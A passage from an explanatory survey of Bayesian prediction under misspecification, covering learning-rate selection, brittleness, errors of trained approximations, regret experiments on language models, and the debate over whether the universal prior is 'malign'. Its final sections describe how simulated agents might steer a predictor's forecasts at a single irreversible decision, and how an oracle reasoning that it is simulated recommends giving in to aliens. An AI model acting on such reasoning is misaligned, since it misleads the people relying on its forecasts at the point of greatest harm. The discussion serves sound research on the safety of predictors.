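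When the best classifier has an error rate of 20 per cent, the construction can keep the Bayesian's error rate at almost 36 per cent, however much data arrive. This happens even if the best classifier has 99 per cent of the prior weight. A steeper prior helps. If the k-th classifier has a weight of about 1/k², a classifier with a perfect record has a prior penalty of about 1,200 bits, and the best classifier comes out ahead in this example. The construction still works when the best error rate is low enough.

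The log-loss bound also limits the number of errors under any prior, because each wrong guess adds at least one bit to the mixture's log loss. If the best classifier is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the Bayesian's long-run average error rate is at most about 29 per cent.

A different selection rule avoids the failure with the same prior. It adds a penalty of √((ln(1/w) + ln m)/2m) to each classifier's observed error rate, where w is the classifier's prior weight and m is the number of examples, and picks the classifier with the lowest total. In the example, the classifier with the perfect record has a total of at least 0.46, while the best classifier, with a weight of 1/2, has a total of about 0.26 (an error rate of 0.20 plus a penalty of 0.06). Grünwald and Langford prove that the rule's error rate approaches the best in the class for any prior that gives every classifier positive weight.

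They expect Bayesians to object that Bayesian inference was never designed for false models. They reply that people doing classification rarely know how the noise arises, so they routinely use Bayesian inference with false models. They concede that Bayesians more often apply this conversion to classifiers with numerical outputs, which the proof does not cover.

### Low log loss from poor hypotheses

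The regression results seem to conflict with the regret bound for log loss, but that bound does not guarantee low squared error. In those experiments, the mixture's expected log loss exceeds that of the best hypothesis by at most about 3 ln n nats plus a constant. Low log loss implies low squared error for any single hypothesis in the class, but a mixture of hypotheses is usually not in the class.

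When the two coins have equal posterior weights, the mixture forecasts 1/2, loses one bit, and does better than either coin's forecast alone. A predictor that picks one of the coins at random and uses its forecast loses 1.21 bits on average.

In the regression experiment, models with many variables fit some of the noise, so they underestimate the noise variance. The mixture therefore confidently predicts an outcome near zero when all the variables are zero, which greatly improves its log loss on these easy points. Its predictions are off on the other points, but uncertainty about the coefficients widens the forecast and limits the log loss, so the gains outweigh the losses. Squared error depends only on the average prediction, which is poor, so confidence on the easy points does not reduce it.

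In one run, the mixture's total log loss after about 90 observations was at least 30 nats lower than that of the best single hypothesis. A Bayesian who believed the model and prior would assign a probability of less than one in ten trillion to a gap that large. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because log loss is also the length of a compressed description of the data. They recommend ordinary Bayesian prediction to anyone who cares only about log loss.

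This kind of failure cannot occur if the class contains every mixture of its members. But for regression, that would mean allowing the noise to follow any mixture of normal distributions, which is impractical. For classification, the nearest mixture in the enlarged class may make more errors than the best original classifier.

### Lowering the learning rate

Grünwald and van Ommen repair the posterior by using a learning rate below ordinary Bayes's 1, which here means raising the likelihood to a power below 1. Their SafeBayes algorithm chooses the rate as follows:

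1. Take a list of candidate rates, such as 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on down to 1/256.
2. For each rate, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the posterior at that rate from the earlier ones.
3. Record the expected log loss of a hypothesis drawn at random from this posterior.
4. Choose the rate with the lowest total.

Step 3 averages the hypotheses' losses instead of taking the loss of their average forecast, so the total can be low only if the posterior favours hypotheses that predict well individually. In the main experiment, the algorithm usually chose a rate near 0.4. It needed about twice as many observations as in the control experiment to reach a given squared error, which is as good as one could expect when half the observations are uninformative zeros. Choosing the rate by the mixture's log loss did not work, because hypercompression gives rates near 1 a low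 log loss.

The theoretical guarantee for SafeBayes assumes that outcomes are drawn independently from a fixed source and that no two hypotheses' probabilities for an outcome differ by more than a fixed factor. It does not cover an opponent who reacts to the forecasts. SafeBayes is designed to find a higher learning rate than Hedge's worst-case rate when the data permit it.

A lower learning rate can also correct an overconfident posterior. If a model assumes a standard deviation of 1 when the true value is 2, its posterior for the mean is centred correctly but too narrow. With plenty of data, a nominal 95 per cent interval then contains the true mean only 67 per cent of the time. A learning rate of 1/4 doubles the interval's width and restores 95 per cent coverage.

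*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) tests four ways of setting the learning rate and measures how often such intervals contain the target. One method adjusts the rate until the intervals have the right coverage on resampled data. Two others match the posterior's expected information gain, or its spread, to a reference value. The table gives the coverage, in per cent, for the most severe misspecification tested in two kinds of model. The linear model is misspecified because the size of the noise depends on one of the variables, and the logistic model because it has the wrong curve for the probability that a patient feels better after treatment.

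| Method | Linear, 100 observations | Linear, 400 | Logistic, 100 | Logistic, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration on resampled data | 98 | 95 | 74 | 24 |
| SafeBayes | 87 | 84 | 75 | 29 |
| Matching information gain | 80 | 81 | 73 | 23 |
| Matching spread | 38 | 69 | 73 | 24 |

In the logistic model, the posterior settles on the wrong value, and no method produced a learning rate that could correct this. More data make the problem worse by shrinking the intervals around the wrong value. When Wu and Martin replaced the likelihood with a loss that directly measured the quantity of interest, calibration achieved 96 per cent coverage with 400 observations and SafeBayes 62 per cent. The calibration method is designed for coverage, whereas SafeBayes is designed for good prediction, which Wu and Martin did not test.

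Researchers are still looking for a reliable way to choose the learning rate. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference*, treat the rate as an unknown to infer. Another option is a posterior predictive check, which compares the data with simulations from the fitted model. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) reports an exact degeneracy in Gaussian models, so such a check cannot always identify the rate. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) proposes another method and notes that none of the methods Wu and Martin compared resolves severe misspecification in all cases. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) focuses on detecting whether the standard analysis is adequate, and its method is insensitive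 to the rate.

### Brittleness

The opponents discussed so far know the model and choose the source of the data, but Owhadi and colleagues consider one who knows the data and alters the model. If the data are continuous, even a tiny change to the model can produce almost any conclusion.

In one example, the task is to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution on the range from 0 to 1, given a single observation near 1/2. The hypotheses have a parameter θ with a uniform prior, and the mean is near 0 for low θ and near 1 for high θ. The original model gives a posterior estimate of 1/2. The opponent then cuts the density of every hypothesis with θ below 0.999 by a factor of a billion in a very narrow interval around the observed value. This hardly changes the hypotheses outside that interval, but it makes the observation almost impossible unless θ is above 0.999, so the posterior estimate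 jumps to nearly 1. A similar change could move it to nearly 0.

Their general theorem measures the alteration by total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event, or by the Prokhorov metric, under which small shifts in location are also small changes. It applies if sufficiently narrow intervals have low probability under every hypothesis, as in most models of continuous data. Sufficiently precise measurements then make the model brittle, however small the permitted alteration and however many observations there are. The possible posterior estimates cover at least the whole range that the original prior allowed.

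Specifying some features of the prior exactly does not remove the problem. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) shows that models can match any finite number of features of the true distribution and still make the largest possible prediction error. But the measurements may have to be extremely precise. If the prior for the mean is uniform and nothing else is fixed, one of the bounds from Owhadi and colleagues shows that a single observation accurate to about one part in a million lets the opponent raise the estimate of the mean from 1/2 to at least 0.9. If the joint distribution of the first three moments is fixed in the same way, the bound requires an accuracy of about 3 parts in 10^15.

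Owhadi and colleagues reply to the objection that the altered models depend on the data by pointing out that the worst case in any analysis of sensitivity to the prior does too. They answer the objection that these models make the data too improbable by requiring every hypothesis to give the data a probability within a factor α of a reference value. They then estimate the probability that a draw exceeds 3/4, allowing any prior under which the distribution's mean is 3/8 on average. The highest possible estimate is 1/2 before seeing the data and 1/(1 + 1/α²) afterwards, which is 0.8 for α = 2 and 0.99 for α = 10. At α = 1 the data are equally probable under every hypothesis, so the highest estimate stays at 1/2, but the Bayesian learns nothing from the data. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict.

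The conclusion depends heavily on how one measures the alteration. Cutting a narrow gap barely changes the probability of any event, but it divides the likelihood of the actual observation by a billion. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, measures the change in the log-likelihood, averaged over the prior, which makes the alteration very large. The paper proves that the posterior moves by at most a constant times the change in the log-likelihood, or times the change in the prior if the likelihood is held fixed. For a change in the prior, measured in total variation, the constant is 2/Z, where Z is the likelihood averaged over the prior, divided by the likelihood's upper limit. If Z is 0.001, a change of 0.0001 in the prior moves the posterior by at most 0.2.

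Owhadi and colleagues agree that Bayesian inference is robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes, as with bits. If an opponent changes each prior weight in a mixture over bits by at most a factor of 2, the mixture's probability for any string also changes by at most a factor of 2. Its total log loss therefore changes by at most one bit, however long the sequence.

The posterior itself becomes less protected as data accumulate, because Z usually falls and Sprungk's constant rises. The lower bounds in Cvetković and Lie's *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (2025) show that this growing sensitivity is not just an artefact of the proof. A given small change in the prior or the likelihood generally moves a more concentrated posterior further.

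## A trained approximation facing an environment it rarely saw

The guarantees for Bayesian mixtures assume that the predictor computes the mixture exactly. No program can do this for the universal prior, and for many other large classes the exact calculation is too slow, so in practice predictors use an approximation. Neth's dilemma concerned disagreement between approximations, but a single approximation that matches the mixture almost perfectly on average can also fail in an environment that the mixture itself would learn quickly. An opponent can exploit this by choosing a hypothesis within the class that has a low prior weight.

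### Learning a mixture from samples

A neural network can learn to predict like a Bayesian mixture without explicitly computing a posterior. Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a task at random from a prior over tasks, such as a coin with a random bias.
2. Generate a sequence from that task.
3. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce its log loss on the sequence.

The training sequences don't come with task labels, so the network is in effect trained on samples from the mixture ξ, which weights each task by its prior probability. The average log loss of a predictor ρ on these sequences is the entropy of ξ plus the KL divergence of ρ from ξ. The entropy doesn't depend on ρ, so the loss is lowest when ρ equals ξ. The parameters stay fixed after training, and the network adapts to a new task only through the symbols it has read.

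Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) applied this to the universal prior in *Learning Universal Predictors*. They generated data by running random programs in a language with seven instructions, stopping each program after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols of output. In theory, a network's forecasts approach those of a normalized universal prior as these limits and the permitted program length grow, if the network can represent the mixture and training finds it. Neither condition is certain to hold.

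All the networks beat a benchmark based on the length of the program that generated each sequence, and their regret was higher when that program was longer. But the benchmark is loose and nobody can compute the universal prior, so Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on sources with a known Bayes-optimal predictor. In these sources, the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. At the training length of 256 bits, the largest Transformer (the type of network behind most language models) matched the optimal predictor. At 1,024 bits, the Transformers failed, while an LSTM, an older type of network, did better. An opponent may therefore be able to defeat such a Transformer just by prolonging the game.

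### The price of a small approximation error

Suppose that training has brought ρ to within η bits of the mixture, meaning that the KL divergence of ρ from ξ is at most η. Li and Teng prove that if the data come from a hypothesis μ with weight w, the total expected squared error of ρ is at most

1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

The first term is of the same order as the bound in Solomonoff's convergence theorem. The second arises because μ may account for only a fraction w of the sequences in the training mixture. An error that averages η bits over the mixture can reach η/w bits if every sequence comes from μ. Under the universal prior, 1/w is about 2^K(μ), so the bound on the error grows exponentially with the environment's complexity instead of linearly.

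No better analysis can remove the second term. For every η above zero, Li and Teng show that there are infinitely many computable environments in which some approximation within η bits of the universal mixture has an error of order K(μ) + η2^K(μ). Their proof spoils the predictor's forecasts after a rare prefix:

1. Choose an environment that outputs one fixed sequence, and a prefix of that sequence to which the mixture gives a small probability q.
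2. Let ρ copy the mixture everywhere except in the N rounds after this prefix. In those rounds, ρ forecasts 1/2 for as long as the data match the chosen sequence.
3. Each changed forecast adds at most one bit of divergence, in a situation that has probability at most q under the mixture. The total divergence is at most qN, so N can be as large as η/q, rounded down.
4. In the chosen environment the prefix is certain to occur, and each changed forecast has a squared error of 1/2.

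For example, there are 2^20 sequences, about a million, that consist of 20 arbitrary bits followed by zeros forever. If each sequence gets the same weight, the exact mixture gives 0 and 1 equal probability for each of the first 20 bits, then predicts zeros with certainty. Its total squared error is 10 and its log loss is 20 bits, whichever sequence the opponent chooses.

If η is 0.01 and the spoiled forecasts come after one 20-bit prefix, which has probability 2^−20, the construction allows 10,485 of them. On that one sequence, the approximation's total squared error is about 5,250 and its log loss is 10,505 bits. The theorem's upper limit on the squared error is about 11,500, roughly twice the error the construction produces.

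The mixture's regret bound also fails for the approximation. The mixture gives the first 10,505 bits of the chosen sequence a probability of 2^−20, but ρ gives them only 2^−10,505. Dominance has to hold on every string, but KL divergence is an average over strings drawn from the mixture, so it can be small even when ρ gives far too little probability to a string the mixture rarely produces.

For the universal prior, the construction needs a prefix that is about as improbable as the whole environment. Li and Teng find one by counting. There are too few short programs to describe all the strings of a given length, so some string has no short description. The environment that outputs this string followed by zeros has a weight close to the string's probability.

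### Averages and shifted priors

If the environment is drawn from the training prior, the approximation does little harm. Its average total squared error exceeds the mixture's by at most η ln 2, which is 0.007 for η = 0.01. In the example, the excess is 0.005 because the spoiled sequence comes up about once in a million draws.

Li and Teng derive this from an identity. The mixture's forecast after any history is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by the posterior. The mean squared distance from a set of values to any point is their variance plus the squared distance from the point to their mean. Replacing ξ with ρ therefore increases the average squared error by exactly the squared difference between the two forecasts, averaged over histories from the mixture. The result also holds for KL divergence, but not for every measure of error. For squared Hellinger distance, which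 compares the square roots of probabilities, the average excess can be of order √η.

A third theorem covers the cases in between. Suppose the test environments come from a different prior that gives no environment more than C times its training weight. The average error then exceeds that of a mixture built for the test prior by at most

ln 2 × (√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))².

If the tests come from a family that holds a fraction s of the training prior, with the same relative weights as in training, C is 1/s. The table gives the resulting limits on the average excess error. The exact mixture also has some excess error, because its prior covers environments outside the family.

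| Family's share of the training prior | Exact mixture | Approximation with η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0 | 0.007 |
| One tenth | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| One thousandth | 6.9 | 28 |
| 2^−20 (about one millionth) | 13.9 | 7,900 |

Changing the universal machine also shifts the prior. If two machines' complexities differ by at most c bits, C can be as large as 4^c. With a difference of 10 bits, C can reach about a million, which is enough to weaken the guarantee to that of the last row.

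Li and Teng suggest that the gap between average and worst cases helps explain why language models do well on benchmarks, which average over many tasks, but poorly in rare environments. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it on language models.

### What the opponent needs to know

The lower bound shows that some approximation fails this badly, not that training will produce it. The average result also limits how many environments can be affected. The total squared difference between the two predictors' forecasts, averaged over the prior, is at most 0.007. A difference of 5,000 in one of the million environments would account for more than half of that limit, so no second environment could have one as large. Alternatively, about 145 environments could each have a difference of 50.

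An opponent who knows only the prior and picks environments at random would therefore need about half a million attempts on average to find the worst one. An opponent who can inspect the network, or who knows what its training data lacked, may find a weak point much sooner.

Gaps in the training data are hard to avoid. If the trainer draws a million sequences from the example's prior, any particular environment has a 39 per cent chance of never appearing. A network may then give that environment's sequence a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite. Li and Teng show that the expected squared error remains bounded, and that the part due to limited data shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows. However, the rate in their proof depends on the square of the rarest sequence's probability. If that probability is 2^−20, the bound becomes useful only after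 trillions of training sequences.

One defence is to train more on the environments that matter. If a family of environments gets a tenth of the training data, the table's second row applies to it, however rare it was before, provided that training still reaches the same η. This doesn't help with environments that nobody anticipated. Ebtekar and colleagues make the related point that, without an initial bias towards some tasks, solving any number of tasks leaves every possible next task equally open.

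Another defence changes the training objective by squaring each sequence's total log loss before averaging. In the example, the spoiled environment adds only 0.01 to an average log loss of 20 bits but 105 to an average squared loss of 400, so correcting it reduces the new objective far more. For this objective, Li and Teng prove a bound that replaces η/w with √(η/w), where η is now the excess squared loss, and adds a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

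Dominance also provides a safeguard, because a Bayesian mixture that gives half its weight to the network and half to a simple predictor loses at most one bit more than the simple predictor on any sequence. With the Krichevsky–Trofimov predictor as the simple predictor, the mixture reduces the loss on the spoiled sequence from 10,505 bits to at most about 123 if half of the first 20 bits are ones.

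### Language models and losses chosen against them

Nobody knows η for a language model, or which prior its training data amount to, so these theorems give no numbers for it. Researchers have instead measured the models' regret directly. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and other models the past losses of each action and asked them to assign a probability to each action in the next round, without mentioning regret in the prompts.

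On most loss sequences, including random and trending ones, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds. In 500-round games with random losses and summarized histories, GPT-4o's regret grew roughly as the 0.85th power of the number of rounds, compared with powers of 0.5 to 0.7 for standard no-regret algorithms. GPT-4 also did well on a strictly alternating sequence that defeats the follow-the-leader algorithm, because it recognized the pattern.

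On two other sequences, Park and colleagues could not rule out, over 20 repetitions, that the regret of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo grew in proportion to the number of rounds. In one, the good and bad actions still alternated, but the losses were noisy. In the other, an adaptive opponent saw the model's probabilities before assigning a loss of 10 to the more likely action and 0 to the other.

As in the game with the experts "always 0" and "always 1", the better action incurs at most half of the total loss, here an average of 5 per round. A model that keeps giving the more probable action a probability of 0.7 has an expected loss of 7 per round, so its regret grows by at least 2 per round. This can be prevented only if the probabilities move towards 1/2, as they do in Hedge with a low learning rate.

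The Transformer architecture itself does not prevent low regret. In *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers*, Anand, Cao and colleagues (2026) construct a two-layer Transformer that runs the weighted majority algorithm. It stores the logarithms of the experts' weights in a memory vector. Attention exponentiates and normalizes its inputs, so it turns these logarithms into a weighted vote. The construction is exact in the limit of perfectly sharp attention. A small Transformer trained with this kind of memory had lower regret on synthetic sequences than DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3-14B, two much larger language models that kept written notes between rounds.

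Models can also be trained to minimize regret. When Park and colleagues did this with small Transformers, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds on both sequences on which GPT-4 had done poorly. In *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, Park, Chen and colleagues (2025) had language models play many games, then trained them on the runs with the lowest regret. This lowered regret in GPT-4o mini and several smaller models. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends the theory to swap regret, which compares an agent's results with those it would have had by consistently replacing one action with another.

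*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) tested more recent models in repeated auctions against bots that reacted to the models' earlier bids. Most of the regret of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came from losing auctions that the best play would have won. For the top two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, about half came from these losses and half from winning at too low a price.

A model that chooses actions instead of stating probabilities also needs to be unpredictable. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) tested this by having models play rock, paper, scissors against a program that knew their probabilities and played the best reply. Models further trained to follow instructions played more deterministically than base models, which are trained only to predict text, and therefore did worse.

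In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six current models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on a version of matching pennies in which one player wins a larger prize for matching on a particular option. That player should still choose each option half the time, because the opponent, whose prizes are unchanged, could exploit any other mix. At the largest prize tested, all six models chose the higher-prize option in at least 95 per cent of their replies. In many replies, the model worked out the correct mix and then picked a single option anyway, in one case reasoning, "But since I have to pick one".

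Foster then offered the models a random number generator. When told exactly which probabilities to use, all six drew a number almost every time and came close to the target. In the game they had to decide for themselves whether to randomize, and some often didn't. Gemma 4 drew a number in only 7 per cent of its decisions when the prize was raised.

To measure how much an opponent could gain from this, Foster used half of each model's replies to choose the opponent's best fixed action, then tested that action on the other half. Against four of the models, the opponent earned between 4 and 14 per cent more than its equilibrium payoff, even though the generator was available. Against Haiku and Luna, which used the generator in most decisions, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. The opponent did not adapt during play, so the test does not measure how much an opponent that learned from each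 round could gain.

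## Simulators inside the universal prior

In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that even a predictor that computed the universal prior exactly, and so avoided the errors of a trained approximation, might have an opponent among its own hypotheses. Some short programs describe entire universes, and the inhabitants of such a universe might want to influence people elsewhere who rely on the prior. They could make their program's output match those people's data for years, then change it when an important decision depends on the forecast. Participants in the debate that followed call a prior malign if such agents can steer its forecasts.

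### Four ways to predict a typist

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu (2020) explains the argument using the task of predicting what someone will type next. A program could simulate the typist and the room, the whole Earth, or the universe from its beginning. The universal prior ignores running time, and the universe's initial state is simpler to describe than the Earth's current state, so simulating the universe may take the fewest bits. But the program also needs instructions for finding the typing in the simulated universe, and these could be long. A fourth program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and display the typing where it is easy to find.

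Xu compares the fourth program to a detour in an awkward programming language. If the language has a command that runs code written in Python, the shortest way to write most programs is to use that command. Similarly, the shortest route to our data may pass through another universe. The steps are as follows:

1. A short program describes a universe with simple laws, where intelligent life evolves and spreads.
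2. The inhabitants discover how simple their laws are. They infer that programs that simulate their universe and output part of it have appreciable weight in the universal prior.
3. They look for other universes where someone uses the prior to make an important decision, and simulate one of these to find out what data the predictor has received.
4. They display the data in places that a short program would be likely to output.
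5. A program that outputs one of those places now predicts the data as well as the true hypothesis does. At the decisive question, the inhabitants display whichever answer serves their aims.

One objection is that a program that switches from true to false data must be longer than one that doesn't. That is correct if the program contains an explicit instruction to switch. But Xu replies that the inhabitants of the simulated universe decide to switch, and their decision follows from that universe's laws, so it adds nothing to the program's length.

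### What the simulators need

The simulators' universe must be simple. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to a fixed rule. Xu estimates that the rule takes 6 bytes in the most favourable programming language, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life takes 8, and an instruction to output one cell at regular intervals takes 2. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though Xu allows a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The estimate for the starting pattern is speculative because Xu extrapolates from much simpler behaviour, such as a 12-cell pattern that copies itself in a related game.

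Some of the inhabitants must also care about influencing other universes. They might want to gain resources there, for example by getting someone to write and run a program that shares their values. Christiano points out that this needn't be likely. If a civilization would attempt it with probability 1/1,000, specifying that it does so adds only about 10 bits to the hypothesis's description.

The inhabitants also need enough computing power to simulate other universes. The prior doesn't penalize long computations, but running them takes resources the inhabitants could use for something else. Xu replies that committing a large amount of resources once might give them influence over many universes. This could still require too many resources if matching the data means simulating another world's history exactly.

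The inhabitants also can't see which part of their universe a program outputs. Christiano answers that they can work out the simplest possibilities and use several at once. Most of their attempts will fail, but most ways of reading data from our universe also fail to output what a particular camera records. In the Game of Life, the simplest choice might be to output a cell from the start, long before life evolves. Xu notes that some very large numbers have short descriptions, so a program that starts reading much later doesn't have to be much longer.

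### The cost of locating the data

The argument depends most on whether the simulators' program can locate our data in fewer bits than the true hypothesis needs. The true hypothesis must specify a universe and then one sensor on one planet at one time. The laws of physics don't single out that sensor, so a program that simulates the universe could equally output measurements from inside a star.

Suppose it takes 400 bits to describe either our universe or the simulators', and another 100 to locate the sensor in ours. If it takes 40 bits to specify where the simulators display their message and 50 to specify that they chose our data, the simulator hypothesis is 10 bits shorter. If a civilization makes the attempt with probability 1/1,000, specifying that it does so adds about 10 bits, which would make the two hypotheses about equal in length.

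The simulators can reduce the number of bits their choice takes by ignoring data that nobody uses for important decisions, and by ignoring anyone whose version of the prior gives their universe little weight. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable version, which would save 20 to 30 bits, and that one in a thousand decisions is important enough, which would save another 10. Participants in the debate call this saving the anthropic update.

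In principle, a program could apply the same restrictions without simulating anybody, by searching directly for important decisions that use the prior. It would get the same saving but output unmanipulated data. Christiano expects such a program to be longer because it would have to contain a definition of the prior, which the inhabitants of a simple universe can work out for themselves.

Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes Wei Dai's version of the argument, in which the simulators share our laws of physics and run a trillion simulations of our planet. If each simulation took about as many bits to specify as the real planet, the simulations together would be a trillion times as likely as the real planet, an advantage of about 40 bits.

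But only a limited number of simulations can have short descriptions, because the instructions that locate them must be self-delimiting. The combined weight of all the simulations in a universe therefore can't exceed the weight of the universe itself. If the simulators' universe and ours are equally simple, the simulators' advantage is at most the number of bits needed to locate the real data in ours.

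Wyeth reduces the question to whether the simulators' laws of physics take more bits to specify than the location of one particular predictor in our universe, and finds the answer unclear. Xu's estimates don't settle it either, because they show only that simulators could take few bits to specify compared with the million or more bytes of data about an important decision. The true hypothesis has to account for the same data, so the answer depends on the difference between the two hypotheses' total bit counts, and nobody can calculate either total.

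### A lead of ten bits

Suppose the simulators' hypotheses start 10 bits ahead, with 1,024 times the weight of the true hypothesis, and both predict every bit correctly until the decisive question. The odds don't change before then, however much data arrives. If we ignore all other hypotheses, the mixture then gives the simulators' answer a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9 per cent.

When the true answer arrives, the mixture incurs a log loss of log₂ 1,025, or just over 10 bits. The error eliminates the simulators' hypotheses, so the mixture makes no further errors. This loss is the most that the log-loss bound allows when the current posterior weights are used as the prior. The same bound implies that the simulators can cause at most 10 wrong yes-or-no guesses.

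However, like Solomonoff's theorem, the bound doesn't restrict when the errors occur. A user can safely ignore 10 bits over a million routine questions, but not when the predictor decides a single irreversible one, because a wrong answer would do its damage before the true one arrived.

Simulators may be able to make some wrong forecasts without being penalized. If a predictor is asked what would happen after each of two actions, only the forecast for the chosen action is checked against data. As a commenter on Wyeth's post points out, a false forecast that dissuades people from taking the better action is never tested.

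The simulators have to concentrate their influence. If they divided their weight equally among 1,024 questions, the mixture would give the wrong answer a probability of only 0.1 per cent on the first question, and it would reach 10 per cent only on the last nine. The total loss would again be just over 10 bits, but almost every forecast would be good.

Rival simulators might also cancel each other out if they pushed in different directions. Xu replies that the simplest of their universes could outweigh the others, or that few simulators would care about the same decision. A hundred equally influential groups could also each act with probability 1 per cent, so that they rarely interfere with each other. By Christiano's accounting, each group would lose about 7 bits by doing this.

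Wei Dai suggests that simulators could stop each simulation after intervening and start another that matches the latest real data, so the threat would never fade. The log-loss bound rules out a constant threat. If the mixture keeps giving an intervention a probability of 1 per cent and none occurs, each miss adds 0.0145 bits of log loss, so a lead of 10 bits lasts for at most about 690 occasions. Wyeth similarly argues that only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so interventions at such moments must eventually become rare, though this could take many years.

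### Obstacles and doubts

Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument and now finds no obvious logical flaw in it, but still sees many obstacles. The simulators' universe has to be simple and yet produce life without intelligence being written into its laws. Life probably also has to evolve fairly early, because specifying a simulation at a very late time could take too many bits. Different simulators may need to coordinate, which is hard for civilizations that can't compute the universal prior themselves. Wyeth also suspects that caring about influence over other universes is a philosophical mistake.

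Our universe must also be computable, and preferably simple, or the simulators would have to run far more simulations to include it. The predictor's user must be able to reason about the simulators well enough for their threats or promises to have any effect. Even if all these conditions hold, Wyeth expects the simulators to have no overwhelming advantage at the start and to lose probability over time. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

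*Malign Prior Arguments*, an index on the forum LessWrong, lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025 about the argument. In one of them, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questions whether the simulators could ever identify their targets. Nobody in a computable universe can compute the universal prior exactly, so the simulators can find only people who use a computable substitute. A substitute designed for practical use would favour fast programs and so give little weight to a program that simulates a whole universe before producing any useful output. Although the simulators could influence the universal prior, they could not influence the faster methods whose use they could predict.

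One reply is that manipulation doesn't require an exact simulation, just as an adviser can learn to influence a government without building a copy of it. This seems right, but it doesn't show that a practical method would give the simulators' program enough weight. Facts about the exact prior also don't automatically apply to its approximations. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that these approximations don't always converge.

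Several participants accept some form of the argument but don't consider it urgent. Charlie Steiner titled a 2022 post "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal." Xu also thinks the problem might not matter in practice, because the prior is so hard to compute.

### An attack or a correct inference

Wyeth used to think that if we are likely to be in a simulation, a good predictor should take this into account and its forecast is not a mistake, but gave up this view after accepting that the universal prior lacks evidence that people have. We know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of the universe and runs on some physical device. The universal prior does not include this information, so it must use bits to specify that its data come from a sensor attached to a computer. Simulators who target only decision makers can do without many of those bits.

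Wyeth compares the argument to one for intelligent design. Someone surprised to be a conscious person and not a rock might conclude that a conscious creator arranged it. That conclusion is tempting only because the person began by treating rocks and people as equally likely observers.

Vanessa Kosoy, in a review published with Xu's post, expects the same problem in any sufficiently powerful AI system that prefers simple explanations and is Cartesian, meaning that its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations. Ordinary physics doesn't explain why such a system sees the world from one particular place, but a hypothesis in which simulators chose that place does. A system capable of reasoning about simulators may therefore find that hypothesis more probable. Kosoy concludes that a reliable defence probably has to remove the Cartesian assumption, and that it is dangerous to rely on a system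 being too weak to think of simulators.

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the case without the universal prior. In his example, humanity is in a dispute with aliens and has a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. Humanity asks the oracle whether, ten years from now, its president will approve of having gone to war or of having accepted the aliens' demands. Ordinary evidence favors war.

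But the oracle reasons that short simulations of an oracle facing a major decision take little compute, so it is probably in one. It estimates that most civilizations able to run such simulations have values closer to the aliens' than to ours. Those civilizations would therefore show the oracle a president who approves if it recommends giving in and disapproves if it recommends war. The oracle predicts these reactions, and humanity gives in.

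Matolcsi identifies two causes of the failure. One is that the oracle has different evidence from the people it advises. A farmer who loses his land to the aliens can object that nobody would simulate his life in detail just to influence an oracle. He therefore has reason to think he is not in such a simulation, even if the oracle is right to suspect that it is.

The other cause, which Matolcsi considers more important, is that humanity asked for a probability without taking the stakes into account. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated oracles for every real one, but a real decision affects a million times as much as a simulated one. A forecast that assumes a simulation is then right in 1,000 cases out of 1,001. Yet the one real case matters 1,000 times as much as all the simulated ones together, so people should act as if the decision is real.

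Whether the universal prior is mistaken therefore depends on why it gives the simulators more weight. If the reason is that the prior doesn't account for being used by a computer, the forecast leaves out evidence we have. If simulated predictors outnumber real ones with the same data, the forecast is correct for most predictors with that data, but someone making a real decision still shouldn't follow it.

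### Correcting the prior

Jessica Taylor examines several remedies in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. In Taylor's example, people ask a predictor what someone in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year, to get the answer immediately.

An obvious fix is to condition the prior on the fact that a predictor of this kind is receiving the data. The true hypothesis would then need fewer bits to locate the sensor. Taylor calls this naturalized induction and points out that it is open to another attack. Aliens could build many such predictors, give them the same data as ours, and follow those data with a manipulative message. If most predictors that receive these data belong to the aliens, a predictor that reasons correctly about its situation will expect the message.

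Ruling out simulations wouldn't help, because the aliens could use real planets. Taylor imagines "zoo" planets that resemble Earth, where tiny machines influence what the person in the room writes.

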